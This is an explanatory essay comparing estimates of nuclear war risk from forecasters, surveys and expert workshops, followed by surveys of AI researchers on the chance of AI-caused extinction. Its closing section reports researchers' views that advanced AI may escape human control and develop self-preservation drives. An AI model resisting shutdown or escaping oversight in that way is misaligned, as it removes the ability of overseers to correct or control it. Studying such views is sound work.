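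J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America who had worked on the US Senate's approval of the New START arms treaty, replied on 26 March. In *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, Scoblic (2022) gave his own estimate for each step in the group's chain.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia fight a nuclear war within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
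| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not been able to leave | 25% | 70% |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Samotsvety's result is 24 in a million, and the individual forecasts ran from 7 to 61 in a million after the group dropped the extremes. For a person with fifty years left, a risk of 24 in a million is equivalent to losing about ten hours of life. The forecasters thought most people would lose more than that by leaving the city, and they advised against leaving. Scoblic's result is about 370 in a million, fifteen times higher.

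### What Scoblic disputed

The forecasters thought that Rodriguez's 0.38% was too high for the years since the Cold War, because governments had new ways to calm a crisis and had learned from close calls. They also trusted the superforecasters more than her other sources. (Their own 0.067% a month works out at 0.8% a year, which is higher than her figure because it includes the effect of the war in Ukraine.)

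Scoblic would have raised the peacetime rate to 0.65%. He pointed out that the forecasters' only example of a new way to calm a crisis was the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but crews can re-aim them in seconds. The United States had cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each, which makes them less tempting targets, but Russia had not done the same. Most of their arms control treaties had collapsed, and both countries were developing low-yield weapons that some specialists think leaders would be more willing to use.

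He was equally doubtful about lessons from close calls. Historians are still finding out what happened in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and the US government had released important documents about the 1983 Able Archer scare only the year before. Even if scholars had learned the lessons, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin were the people who needed to know them.

This argument about the peacetime rate does not directly affect Scoblic's final number, because he estimated his first step another way. He gave a 5% chance that NATO and Russia would fight a conventional war within a year, with at least 100 troops killed, and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. Multiplying these gives 1.25% a year, or about 0.10% a month. He based the 25% on his own judgement and the widely varying answers of specialists he had asked informally.

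The two chains differ most on the probability that a nuclear war between NATO and Russia would include a strike on London. An estimate of 18% implies an 82% chance that the war would end without one. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone could control such a war, and they have almost no evidence. Scoblic considered 50% reasonable but settled on a higher figure. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on political centres, and leaders under attack would be angry and short of time. The general commanding American nuclear forces said in 2018 that the annual command exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

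Scoblic also thought the forecasters were too optimistic about people's chances of escaping. He took their question to be whether people could get out after nuclear war had begun in Europe, when escalation might give them little time and many others would also be trying to leave.

### The forecasters' reply

Two of the forecasters, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, answered that their readers would leave much earlier, at the first serious warning signs, and cited a list that one Londoner had published. Scoblic accepted that anyone who followed the list would have a much better chance, but he wondered how many people would do so and stay away for months. His own chain supports the forecasters on this point, because he thought conventional fighting would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange and give Londoners a warning. For the same reason, Scoblic, who lived a few blocks from the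 White House, wasn't advising anyone to leave.

They also objected to Rodriguez's simple average and preferred the geometric mean of 0.13%. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate a bit, and said he hadn't looked closely at how she reached hers.

On escalation, they argued that not knowing the answer is no reason to say 50%. If the possible outcomes are an isolated accident, a war confined to Ukraine, a war confined to Europe and a war that reaches London, complete ignorance would give each a probability of 25%. The probability for London would then be lower because both sides fear losing their capitals. Scoblic replied that the 25% depends on how the outcomes are divided. Splitting a war in Ukraine into one battlefield, one region and the whole country would lower the probability for London without any new evidence. He was right, but the same objection applies to the 50%, which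 comes from a list of two outcomes.

The evacuation question and the choice of average don't fully explain the tenfold gap, though Yagudin and Sempere thought they did. Using the forecasters' 25% for evacuation lowers Scoblic's result to about 130 in a million, which is still more than five times the forecasters' own. Most of the remaining gap comes from the chance that a nuclear war would reach London, which the choice of average doesn't affect, and the two sides never settled the disagreement.

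### A war year and a warning about Crimea

For *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), the prediction platform Metaculus recruited 13 people with strong forecasting records. As of 24 March, their median estimate was a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia (at least 100 warheads launched by each side) by the end of the year. Because about nine months of the year remained, this is equivalent to roughly 0.45% a year, close to Rodriguez's long-run figure for an exchange of any size. The forecasters considered a false alarm or other mistake the most likely cause. They gave a 2% chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone outside Russia.

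By October 2022 Russia was losing ground and had declared four Ukrainian regions part of its territory. Samotsvety's update that month gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and 16% within a year. The seven forecasters' answers for the year ran from 0.5% to 42%. The group put the chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine in the following year at 9.6% if Russia did use one, about seventy times the 0.13% chance it gave to nuclear conflict elsewhere if Russia didn't.

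Their answers were not fully consistent. Multiplying their probabilities for each step gave a 0.02% chance of a strike on London, but they gave 0.066% when asked directly about October. The direct answer should have been lower, because the chain of steps also allowed for slower escalation over the following months. Sempere considered a threefold difference fairly normal for probabilities below 1%, which suggests that any single figure this small is only rough.

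American intelligence agencies were more worried. Sanger reported in the New York Times in March 2024, in *Biden's Armageddon Moment*, that the CIA had warned of a 50% or higher chance of nuclear use if Ukrainian forces broke through the Russian lines and looked ready to retake Crimea. In intercepted conversations, a senior Russian commander had discussed how to detonate a nuclear weapon on the battlefield, although there was no sign that Russia was moving any. Bob Woodward's book *War*, as quoted by the Russian news agency TASS, says the White House estimate rose from 5% to 10% and then to 50%, with no mention of Crimea.

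Whether the 50% was conditional on a threat to Crimea makes a large difference. Suppose it was, and that Ukraine had a 10% chance of threatening Crimea within the year, with a 1% chance of nuclear use otherwise. The total chance of nuclear use that year would then be 5.9%, which adds about 0.07 percentage points to the average yearly chance over the 81 years since 1945. An unconditional 50% would add 0.6 points, as much as Kennedy's higher figure for the Cuban missile crisis.

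A 50% estimate for a crisis and a 1% long-run average can therefore both be right. The average is

(share of years with such a crisis × chance of use in those years) + (share of other years × chance of use in those years)

If one year in fifty brings a crisis with a 50% chance of nuclear use, and every other year carries a 0.05% chance, the average yearly chance is 1.05%, almost exactly Rodriguez's figure. A foundation planning its spending for the next thirty years needs that average, but someone deciding whether to stay in London in October 2022 needed the estimate for that month.

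Not all differences between estimates can be reconciled this way. Swift Centre forecasters, whose work appeared in UnHerd (2022) that October, considered a scenario in which Russia lost the Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, bringing Ukrainian troops to the edge of Crimea. They estimated a 3.2% chance of a nuclear attack in the month after that loss. The CIA's estimate for a very similar scenario was about fifteen times higher. The different time frames may explain part of the gap, and the CIA had the intercepts. One of the Swift Centre forecasters also reasoned that using a nuclear weapon would have made most sense before Russia lost the regions, so not having used one by then would be a sign of restraint.

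Events haven't settled which estimate was better. Ukrainian forces never came close to retaking Crimea, so the absence of a nuclear attack is hardly evidence against the CIA's 50% estimate. An American warning may also have lowered the risk. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, Woodward describes the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, telling his Russian counterpart that any nuclear use would change the world. Kühn (2025), in *The Fall Crisis of 2022*, reviewed the main theories of why states refrain from using nuclear weapons and found that each could explain Russia's restraint to some degree, but that no verifiable evidence could decide between them.

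### Podvig's objection

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thought the whole exercise was misguided. Amy Nelson and Alexander Montgomery set out his argument in Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* (2022): nuclear strikes are so rare that nobody can calculate their frequency, so it is meaningless to turn that frequency into a probability. Seth Baum, one of the researchers behind the fourteen-scenario model and the fault tree, answered that this rules out only probabilities based on frequencies, and that people can still hold degrees of belief about each route to war and revise them as evidence comes in.

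Nelson and Montgomery agree with Podvig about frequencies, and don't think Baum's answer makes the numbers usable in policy. They see no way to decide between Kennedy's estimate for 1962 and Bundy's, or to combine the two. They add that outsiders can see Russia's threats but not the private efforts to calm things down, so outsiders raise their estimates with each new threat, even when it only repeats an old one. They recommend identifying the paths to nuclear use and making them less attractive, without estimating how likely each one is.

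In October 2022, the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied guesses of 30%, 80% and 70% in *Why I think there’s a one-in-six chance* to estimate the chance of an imminent major war between the United States and Russia. Samotsvety's forecasts implied a chance of only about 1.6% that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine and that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond the country. Tegmark's arithmetic is correct, but no record of past cases could show which estimate was closer to the truth.

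Still, a government with limited time has to decide which paths to close first, and that depends partly on which are more likely. Numbers also helped Scoblic and the forecasters find where they disagreed. Without numbers, both sides could have called a strike on London unlikely but possible, without noticing that they differed by a factor of nearly four on how likely a nuclear war was to reach the city.

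James Acton, another nuclear specialist, takes a position between Podvig's and Baum's. In a comment that Scoblic quotes, Acton strongly supports probabilistic forecasting but says that the chance of nuclear use is too uncertain to estimate even to the nearest power of ten. If he is right, forecasters should give a very wide range. The three inputs behind Rodriguez's 0.38% run from 0.01% to 0.9%, and even that range leaves out the uncertainty within each input.

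## Surveys of nuclear experts and superforecasters

Acton doubts that anyone can estimate the chance of nuclear use to the nearest power of ten, but researchers have still asked for estimates. The largest survey is by Williams and colleagues (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risk.

### The 2024 survey

The researchers first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy to find out which future events would change their estimates. They then emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional networks. Applicants needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. In spring 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed a survey on the risk, and nearly all of them completed another on policy that summer. The median participant spent nine hours on the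 two surveys. The institute also gave a shorter version to 401 members of the public, whom it had recruited through Facebook advertisements.

The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to cause a catastrophe, with more than 10 million deaths, by 2045.

| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median per year | Middle half per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% | 0.05% to 0.97% |
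| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% | 0.007% to 0.11% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.50% | 0.05% to 2.0% |

The experts disagreed with one another more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of five, while the experts' upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of twenty. The experts' mean is higher than their median. Williams and colleagues don't report the mean, but the quartiles alone imply that it was at least about 6%, and a few very high answers probably pushed it well above that.

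Participants who gave high forecasts pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Some feared that disinformation could turn a crisis into a war. Those who gave low forecasts pointed to the absence of nuclear use since 1945, better safety mechanisms, and leaders' strong reasons to avoid a war that would destroy their own countries. Some also thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they considered unlikely even if someone used a nuclear weapon.

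Experts' general views explained surprisingly little of the disagreement. Those who thought deterrence was inherently fragile gave somewhat higher forecasts than those who thought it could be robust. People at advocacy organisations also gave higher forecasts, and people with government ties gave lower ones. All these differences could easily be due to chance. Years of experience made no significant difference.

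The researchers also asked everyone to guess the experts' median forecast. The third of experts who guessed worst gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the third who guessed best. People often assume that others share their views, so someone with an unusually high forecast would tend to guess badly for that reason alone. The result therefore does not show that the highest forecasts came from people with poor judgement.

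### What would change the forecasts

Participants also estimated how likely each event on a long list was to happen before 2030, and how their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew it would happen.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: change in risk | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills over 500 in a year | 5% | ×3.1 | 1.8% | ×2.8 |
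| The same between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | ×3 | 5.5% | ×1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | ×2.3 | 19% | ×1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills over 500 in a year | 20% | ×1.4 | 6.5% | ×1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | ×1.5 | 30% | ×1.2 |
| Someone deliberately detonates a nuclear weapon, other than in a test | 1% | ×4 | 0.5% | ×6.7 |

Multiplying an event's probability by the factor by which it would raise the risk gives the share of the total risk that lies in futures where the event happens. For the experts, that share is about 58% for an invasion of Taiwan and 16% for fighting between Russia and the United States. Fighting with Russia would raise the risk more, but Taiwan accounts for a larger share because the experts thought an invasion was five times as likely. An invasion would raise a 5% forecast to 11.5%, while reaching 2030 without one would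 lower it to about 2.8%.

These shares are rough, because the medians for different questions come from different people, and only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters estimated how an invasion of Taiwan would change the risk. The figures also don't isolate the effect of an event itself. When estimating the risk if China invades Taiwan, participants could consider what an invasion would imply about how hostile China and the United States had become.

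The median participant in each group would not change their forecast if a nuclear weapon went off by accident. About 15% of participants would lower theirs, because they thought the shock might push governments to take more precautions. An American promise never to use nuclear weapons first would also leave the median forecast unchanged.

The experts' answers about detonations are hard to reconcile with their main forecast. They gave a 1% chance of a deliberate detonation before 2030, and a 1.3% chance of one by a country that wrongly believed it was under attack. Together these come to about 0.4% a year. For the yearly chance of catastrophe to be 0.24%, more than half of such detonations would have to lead to over 10 million deaths. Yet the typical expert said a deliberate detonation would raise the risk of catastrophe fourfold, raising a 5% forecast to only 20%. If only a fifth of detonations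 led to catastrophe, the yearly chance of a detonation would have to be more than 1% to give the same 0.24%.

The experts may have expected nuclear use to become more likely after 2030, or the medians may be inconsistent with each other. Either way, this survey doesn't support a single yearly chance of nuclear use, because its answers can imply anything from 0.4% to over 1%.

For policies, Williams and colleagues asked only about the effect of the policy itself, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments. Both groups thought the most effective of six general policies would be a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. "Failsafe reviews", in which each government looks for ways that a false alarm, malfunction or human error could lead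 to a launch, came next. The experts thought these would cut the risk by 20%, as would limits on AI in nuclear command systems. The other three policies were a ban on nuclear tests, a ban on producing material for weapons, and an end to the American president's sole authority to order a launch. The experts expected each of these to cut the risk by about 10%, although 8% of them thought that ending sole authority would increase it.

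The experts thought all six policies together would halve the risk, and the superforecasters thought they would cut it by 42%. Halving the experts' yearly figure gives 0.12%, which is still more than twice what the superforecasters expected without any of the policies. The experts also thought the policies were unlikely to be adopted. They gave the communications network a 15% chance of adoption, so its expected reduction in risk is less than 4%.

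### Earlier surveys and the events they asked about

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the superforecasters, asked specialists and interested non-specialists about nuclear war. Williams and colleagues list the answers of 11 nuclear experts from the 1997 survey. Their median estimate was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years, and the 23 non-specialists gave 30%. Both figures are equivalent to about 0.7% a year. The question excluded warning shots but set no minimum death toll.

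Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to 132 security specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 and received 85 replies. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported a median estimate of 20% for the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years, or 2.2% a year. The mean was 29.2%, or 3.4% a year. Estimates for the next five years varied widely, with six people putting the chance at or near zero and nine putting it at 50% or more.

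Lugar's question covered terrorism, and 79% of those who answered thought a terrorist nuclear attack was more likely than one by a government. Writers who cited the survey sometimes misstated its question. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) quotes an academic paper that misreported the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

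Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. The fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters in 2024 fits this explanation. But Tetlock's experts and non-specialists gave almost the same answer, and the public's median in 2024 was twice the experts'. If experts exaggerate, people without a professional stake seem to exaggerate at least as much.

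Another common criticism is weaker. In December 2009, the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a very bad year for Lugar's five-year forecasts to be valid. But even counting both the 10% risk of a nuclear attack and the median 25% risk of a radiological attack on a major part of a city, the chance that neither would happen was about 68% if the two were independent.

In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21), a think tank, asked 50 national security experts about a nuclear war that would kill more people than the Second World War did (about 80 million). Williams and colleagues give the median as 5% over 25 years in their text, but their table gives 6.8% by 2030. PS21's announcement (PS21, 2015) and an article by its director, *Is the risk of nuclear war rising* (Apps, 2015), both give 6.8% over the next 20 years. This comes to 0.35% a year, not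 the 0.45% in Williams and colleagues' table. PS21's full report lists both 5% and 8.53% for this question. The 5% is probably the median, and 6.8% is the midpoint between the two. Using 5% would lower the yearly chance to 0.26%, very close to the experts' figure in 2024.

PS21's experts also gave probabilities for smaller nuclear wars. Over the same 20 years, Apps reports a 9% chance of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, 6% for a nuclear detonation in a war between Iran and its enemies, 6% for a nuclear war involving North Korea, 4% for one between Russia and NATO, and 2% for one between the United States and China. If these five risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 24%, or 1.4% a year. That would be four times the probability the same 50 people gave for a nuclear war with a death toll of 80 million.

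| Survey | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts, 1997 | Use in combat, excluding warning shots | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | Any attack with a nuclear explosion, including terrorism | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | One of five regional or great-power nuclear wars | 1.4% |
| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear war killing over 80 million | 0.35% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024: experts | Over 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
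| Williams and colleagues, 2024: superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Lugar's experts and those of 2024 estimated the risk of different events, which could account for most of the ninefold gap between their figures. If terrorist attacks made up three quarters of the risk that Lugar's experts estimated, the chance of an attack by a government would be about 0.55% a year, slightly below the figure from Tetlock's experts. If somewhat under half of those government attacks killed more than 10 million people, the result would match the 0.24% from 2024. Nobody asked Lugar's experts for either fraction, so this shows only that the two surveys could be consistent.

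In other comparisons, the estimates vary less with the number of deaths than they should. PS21's experts gave a slightly higher yearly chance for 80 million deaths than the 2024 experts gave for 10 million. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave about the same yearly chance for the death of a tenth of humanity as those in 2024 gave for 10 million deaths, although the 2022 threshold was eighty times higher. These were different groups at different times, and the war in Ukraine may have affected both comparisons. But people may also estimate the chance of a terrible nuclear war without adjusting much for the death toll in the question.

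Differences in the event being forecast also can't explain why people disagree when they answer the same question. All 110 experts in 2024 saw the same wording, yet the 75th percentile of their answers was twenty times the 25th. *Framing the Questions*, by Scouras, reviews the Lugar survey and other estimates and finds that they differ widely. Scouras thinks studying the risk can still help policymakers, even if it is unlikely to produce a precise figure.

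### Who answered, and what they saw first

None of these surveys used a random sample. Lugar invited people whose opinions he respected and said the result wasn't a scientific poll. The 2024 researchers sought a wider range of views by asking people to nominate colleagues who disagreed with them as well as colleagues who agreed. Even so, a quarter of their experts came from the United States and 15% from Pakistan, with very few from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East. The survey was available only in English. It therefore had little direct input from Russia, China or the Koreas, even though many of the questions depended on what those governments would do. Most of the experts worked at universities or think tanks, and 40% were under 35.

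Experts may also overrate the conflicts they study. Those who chose to answer questions about Korea thought there was a 28% chance that Korea would be the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened, while the other experts said 20%. Experts on Russia and on China also gave higher probabilities for the conflicts they study, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

Wording affects the public's answers even more. In a February 2024 poll of 1,000 American adults, 67% called a nuclear war involving their country within ten years "very likely" or "fairly likely". The public's median estimate in the 2024 survey was only 10% for a catastrophe over 21 years. The events and samples differ, but people may also mean different things by "likely" when they aren't asked for a number.

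Williams and colleagues also linked the survey questions to fact sheets with historical data, which could anchor participants' answers. The sheet on detonations included six lists of nuclear close calls, with rates from one every two years to one every 24 years, and a statement that no accidental or mistaken detonation was known. The fact sheets probably made the forecasts better informed, but they also mean the forecasts aren't independent of estimates based on near misses, such as Hellman's.

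Reaching 2045 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer to the truth. Someone who initially considered the experts' 5% and the superforecasters' 1% equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' figure a probability of just 51%.

### The Carnegie workshops

In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) asked what would happen after a particular crisis had begun, rather than asking about the whole world over decades. They held three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants, one of whom was Scoblic, included nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters with strong records, as well as some psychologists and scientists.

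Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would climb from each of these levels to the next:

1. another 100 deaths
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
3. the adversary detonates a nuclear weapon in the region
4. the United States uses a nuclear weapon
5. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state

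They could also allow for a crisis that skipped levels. They discussed how each step might happen but did not share their estimates, to avoid anchoring on one another's.

Participants' estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and by twenty for the probability that one China crisis would lead to a nuclear strike on an American state. Kwong and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the crisis repeats every second. A strike would then typically take 11 seconds to occur on one participant's estimate, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe on another's. The differences were so large that the researchers couldn't tell whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous.

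Unlike in the 2024 survey, forecasters and specialists did not give systematically different probabilities, but with so few people and such a wide spread of answers, the workshops could easily have missed a fivefold difference. The two groups disagreed about timing. Nuclear specialists generally expected a conflict to unfold quickly, and some said a one-year limit would hardly have changed their answers. Forecasters mostly expected slower escalation and would have lowered their estimates under that limit.

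Participants broadly agreed that the adversary's first nuclear detonation would most likely be a test or demonstration, and that the United States probably wouldn't respond with a nuclear weapon. In about two thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war would most likely stop after the adversary's first use, and that a strike on an American state was the least likely ending. These estimates don't clearly support the Samotsvety forecasters over Scoblic, who expected a nuclear war with Russia to reach London. The workshops counted a test over the sea as nuclear use, and it is much easier to stop after a test than after an attack on a city.

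Most participants said that escalation was hard to predict, but they made confident forecasts. On average, each participant put a 70% to 75% chance on a strike against an American state coming about by a single route out of sixteen. For every crisis, the group named at least five different routes as the most likely, so many of them must have been overconfident.

Kwong and colleagues attribute the wide spread to real disagreement about how escalation works, not to forecasting as a method. This is only partly convincing, because multiplying the probabilities of several steps magnifies small disagreements. Giving each of the five steps a 10% chance produces an estimate of one in 100,000, while giving each a 1% chance produces one in 10 billion. Kwong and colleagues note that Samotsvety's forecasters, who also multiplied steps, originally gave estimates for London that spanned nearly seven orders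 of magnitude, before the group dropped the extremes. The 2024 survey asked for the final probability directly and got a much narrower spread, at least among the middle half of answers. But asking directly doesn't remove the disagreement about each step, and may only hide it.

They conclude that forecasting can't yet give reliable probabilities of nuclear escalation or reliably show how a leader's choices would change them. They still think it is worth doing because it shows how little anyone knows and where people disagree. They urge forecasters to report the uncertainty along with the number, and to round to one significant figure or even to the nearest power of ten. To one significant figure, the 2024 results are roughly 0.2% and 0.05% a year. Any further digits come from the calculation and don't make the estimates more precise.

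The workshop participants' answers also implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's nuclear alert, if one occurred, would come before the crisis had killed 100 people. Kwong and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to prevent early alerts, a suggestion that doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Governments understand such alerts better than nuclear war because alerts have happened before.

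### Since the 2024 survey

The two events that would have raised the experts' forecasts most clearly, a war between Russia and NATO and an invasion of Taiwan, had not happened by December 2026. India and Pakistan did fight in May 2025, after an attack in Kashmir killed 26 people. The experts thought such fighting would raise the risk by 40% if it reached the survey question's threshold of 500 deaths, but the official death tolls were well below that. The Kashmir attack fell just short of the 30-death threshold in another question, about terrorism in India that its government blamed on groups based in Pakistan. The median participant said such an attack would not change the risk, but this one led to fighting between two nuclear powers within weeks.

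The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is harder to relate to the forecasts. Participants considered Israel and Iran as a possible source of a nuclear catastrophe, but the list of events before 2030 didn't include a war between them. It did include Iran acquiring nuclear weapons, which would raise the experts' forecast from 5% to 7.5%. The war could make an Iranian bomb less likely by destroying Iranian facilities, or more likely by convincing Iran's leaders that they need one. The survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

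Arms control has also weakened since the survey, as the New START treaty expired in February 2026. Of the experts who answered the policy questions on Russia and NATO, 25 considered a successor treaty. They thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20%, but gave it only a 20% chance of happening.

Newer forecasts don't replace the 2024 figures. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) reports that the Swift Centre, the forecasting group that studied the Kherson scenario in 2022, produced forecasts on India and Pakistan and on Israel and Iran within 12 hours, but the recap gives no probabilities. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a later article that mentions the renewed hostility between India and Pakistan, but its medians of 5% and 1% come from the original survey.

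The Atlantic Council, another think tank, has polled security experts in more than 60 countries. According to the news report *Global war fears rising among security experts*, about 48% of them expected at least one country to use nuclear weapons in the coming ten years. The report links nuclear use to the outbreak of a larger war in a single sentence, so it isn't clear whether the experts were assuming such a war. The 48% is also a share of experts rather than a probability. If half of them thought the chance was 55% and the other half 5%, half would expect nuclear use, but the average probability would be 30%.

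## Surveys of AI researchers

AI has no record of near misses like the nuclear ones of 1962 and 1983, so estimates of AI catastrophe depend even more on opinion than estimates of nuclear war do. Researchers usually collect these opinions by surveying the people who build AI.

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 2,778 took part, which made it the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

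### Four versions of the question

Each respondent received one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Nearly all also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the exact wordings and averages.

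| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, assuming it exists, turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

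The median estimate was 5% for extinction caused by AI and 10% for extinction caused specifically by losing control of AI, even though the second is one form of the first and so can't be more likely. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once more than half of them say at least 10%. But the means also differ by more than chance would easily explain in samples this large. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. Naming a way for the disaster to happen probably made it easier to imagine.

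Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only slightly. Respondents either expected nearly all the danger within a century or paid little attention to the limit, much as nuclear experts seem to pay little attention to the death toll.

The broader question produced a much lower mean, even though it assumed the technology would exist, which should have raised the answers. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, so giving extinction a higher probability meant lowering the probability of another outcome.

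The answers have varied less over time than between wordings of the question. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2% in another team's 2019 survey, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for this question fell from 14% to 9%, while the answers to the first two extinction questions barely changed. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote its *FAQ*, a defence of its methods.

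### Supplying the missing date

Only the question with a 100-year limit converts directly to a yearly probability. The median answer works out to 0.05% a year and the mean to 0.16%. Converting answers to the other questions requires assuming a time period.

| Total | Yearly chance if spread evenly to 2100 | Yearly chance if packed into ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.14% | 1.0% |
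| 16.2% | 0.24% | 1.8% |

The lowest and highest of these yearly figures differ by a factor of 25, though all the totals come from the same survey.

Respondents' forecasts of AI progress are too inconsistent to settle which period to use. Taken together, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047 but gave the full automation of labour the same chance only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence also depended on the question's format. It was 34 years away for people who estimated probabilities for fixed years and 17 years away for those who estimated years for fixed probabilities.

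Some of these forecasts have already proved far too slow. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who is sceptical that AI will cause extinction, describes the reaction to AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). If most of the danger begins when machines outperform people, and that happens sooner than respondents expected, the same 5% is spread over fewer years and the yearly chance is higher.

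### The 85% who did not answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that it paid respondents, and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. It also found that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

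This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a group of worried enthusiasts, but a modest bias could still move the median. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of the people who didn't respond would have said the same, the median for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be below 5%, perhaps 2% or 3%. The survey therefore supports "a few per cent" better than exactly 5%.

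Some known biases also run in opposite directions. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes of both kinds. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

People may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. In the 2022 tournament, the public's estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question came with examples of rare events. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less prone to this error because they are used to numbers. They add that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher probabilities, whereas practice with small probabilities should have lowered their estimates. But people who already consider a risk large have more reason to think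 about it, which weakens this argument.

### Field's two camps

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the causes of such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

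Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one camp see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other camp see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation. Many people don't fit neatly into either camp, though. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

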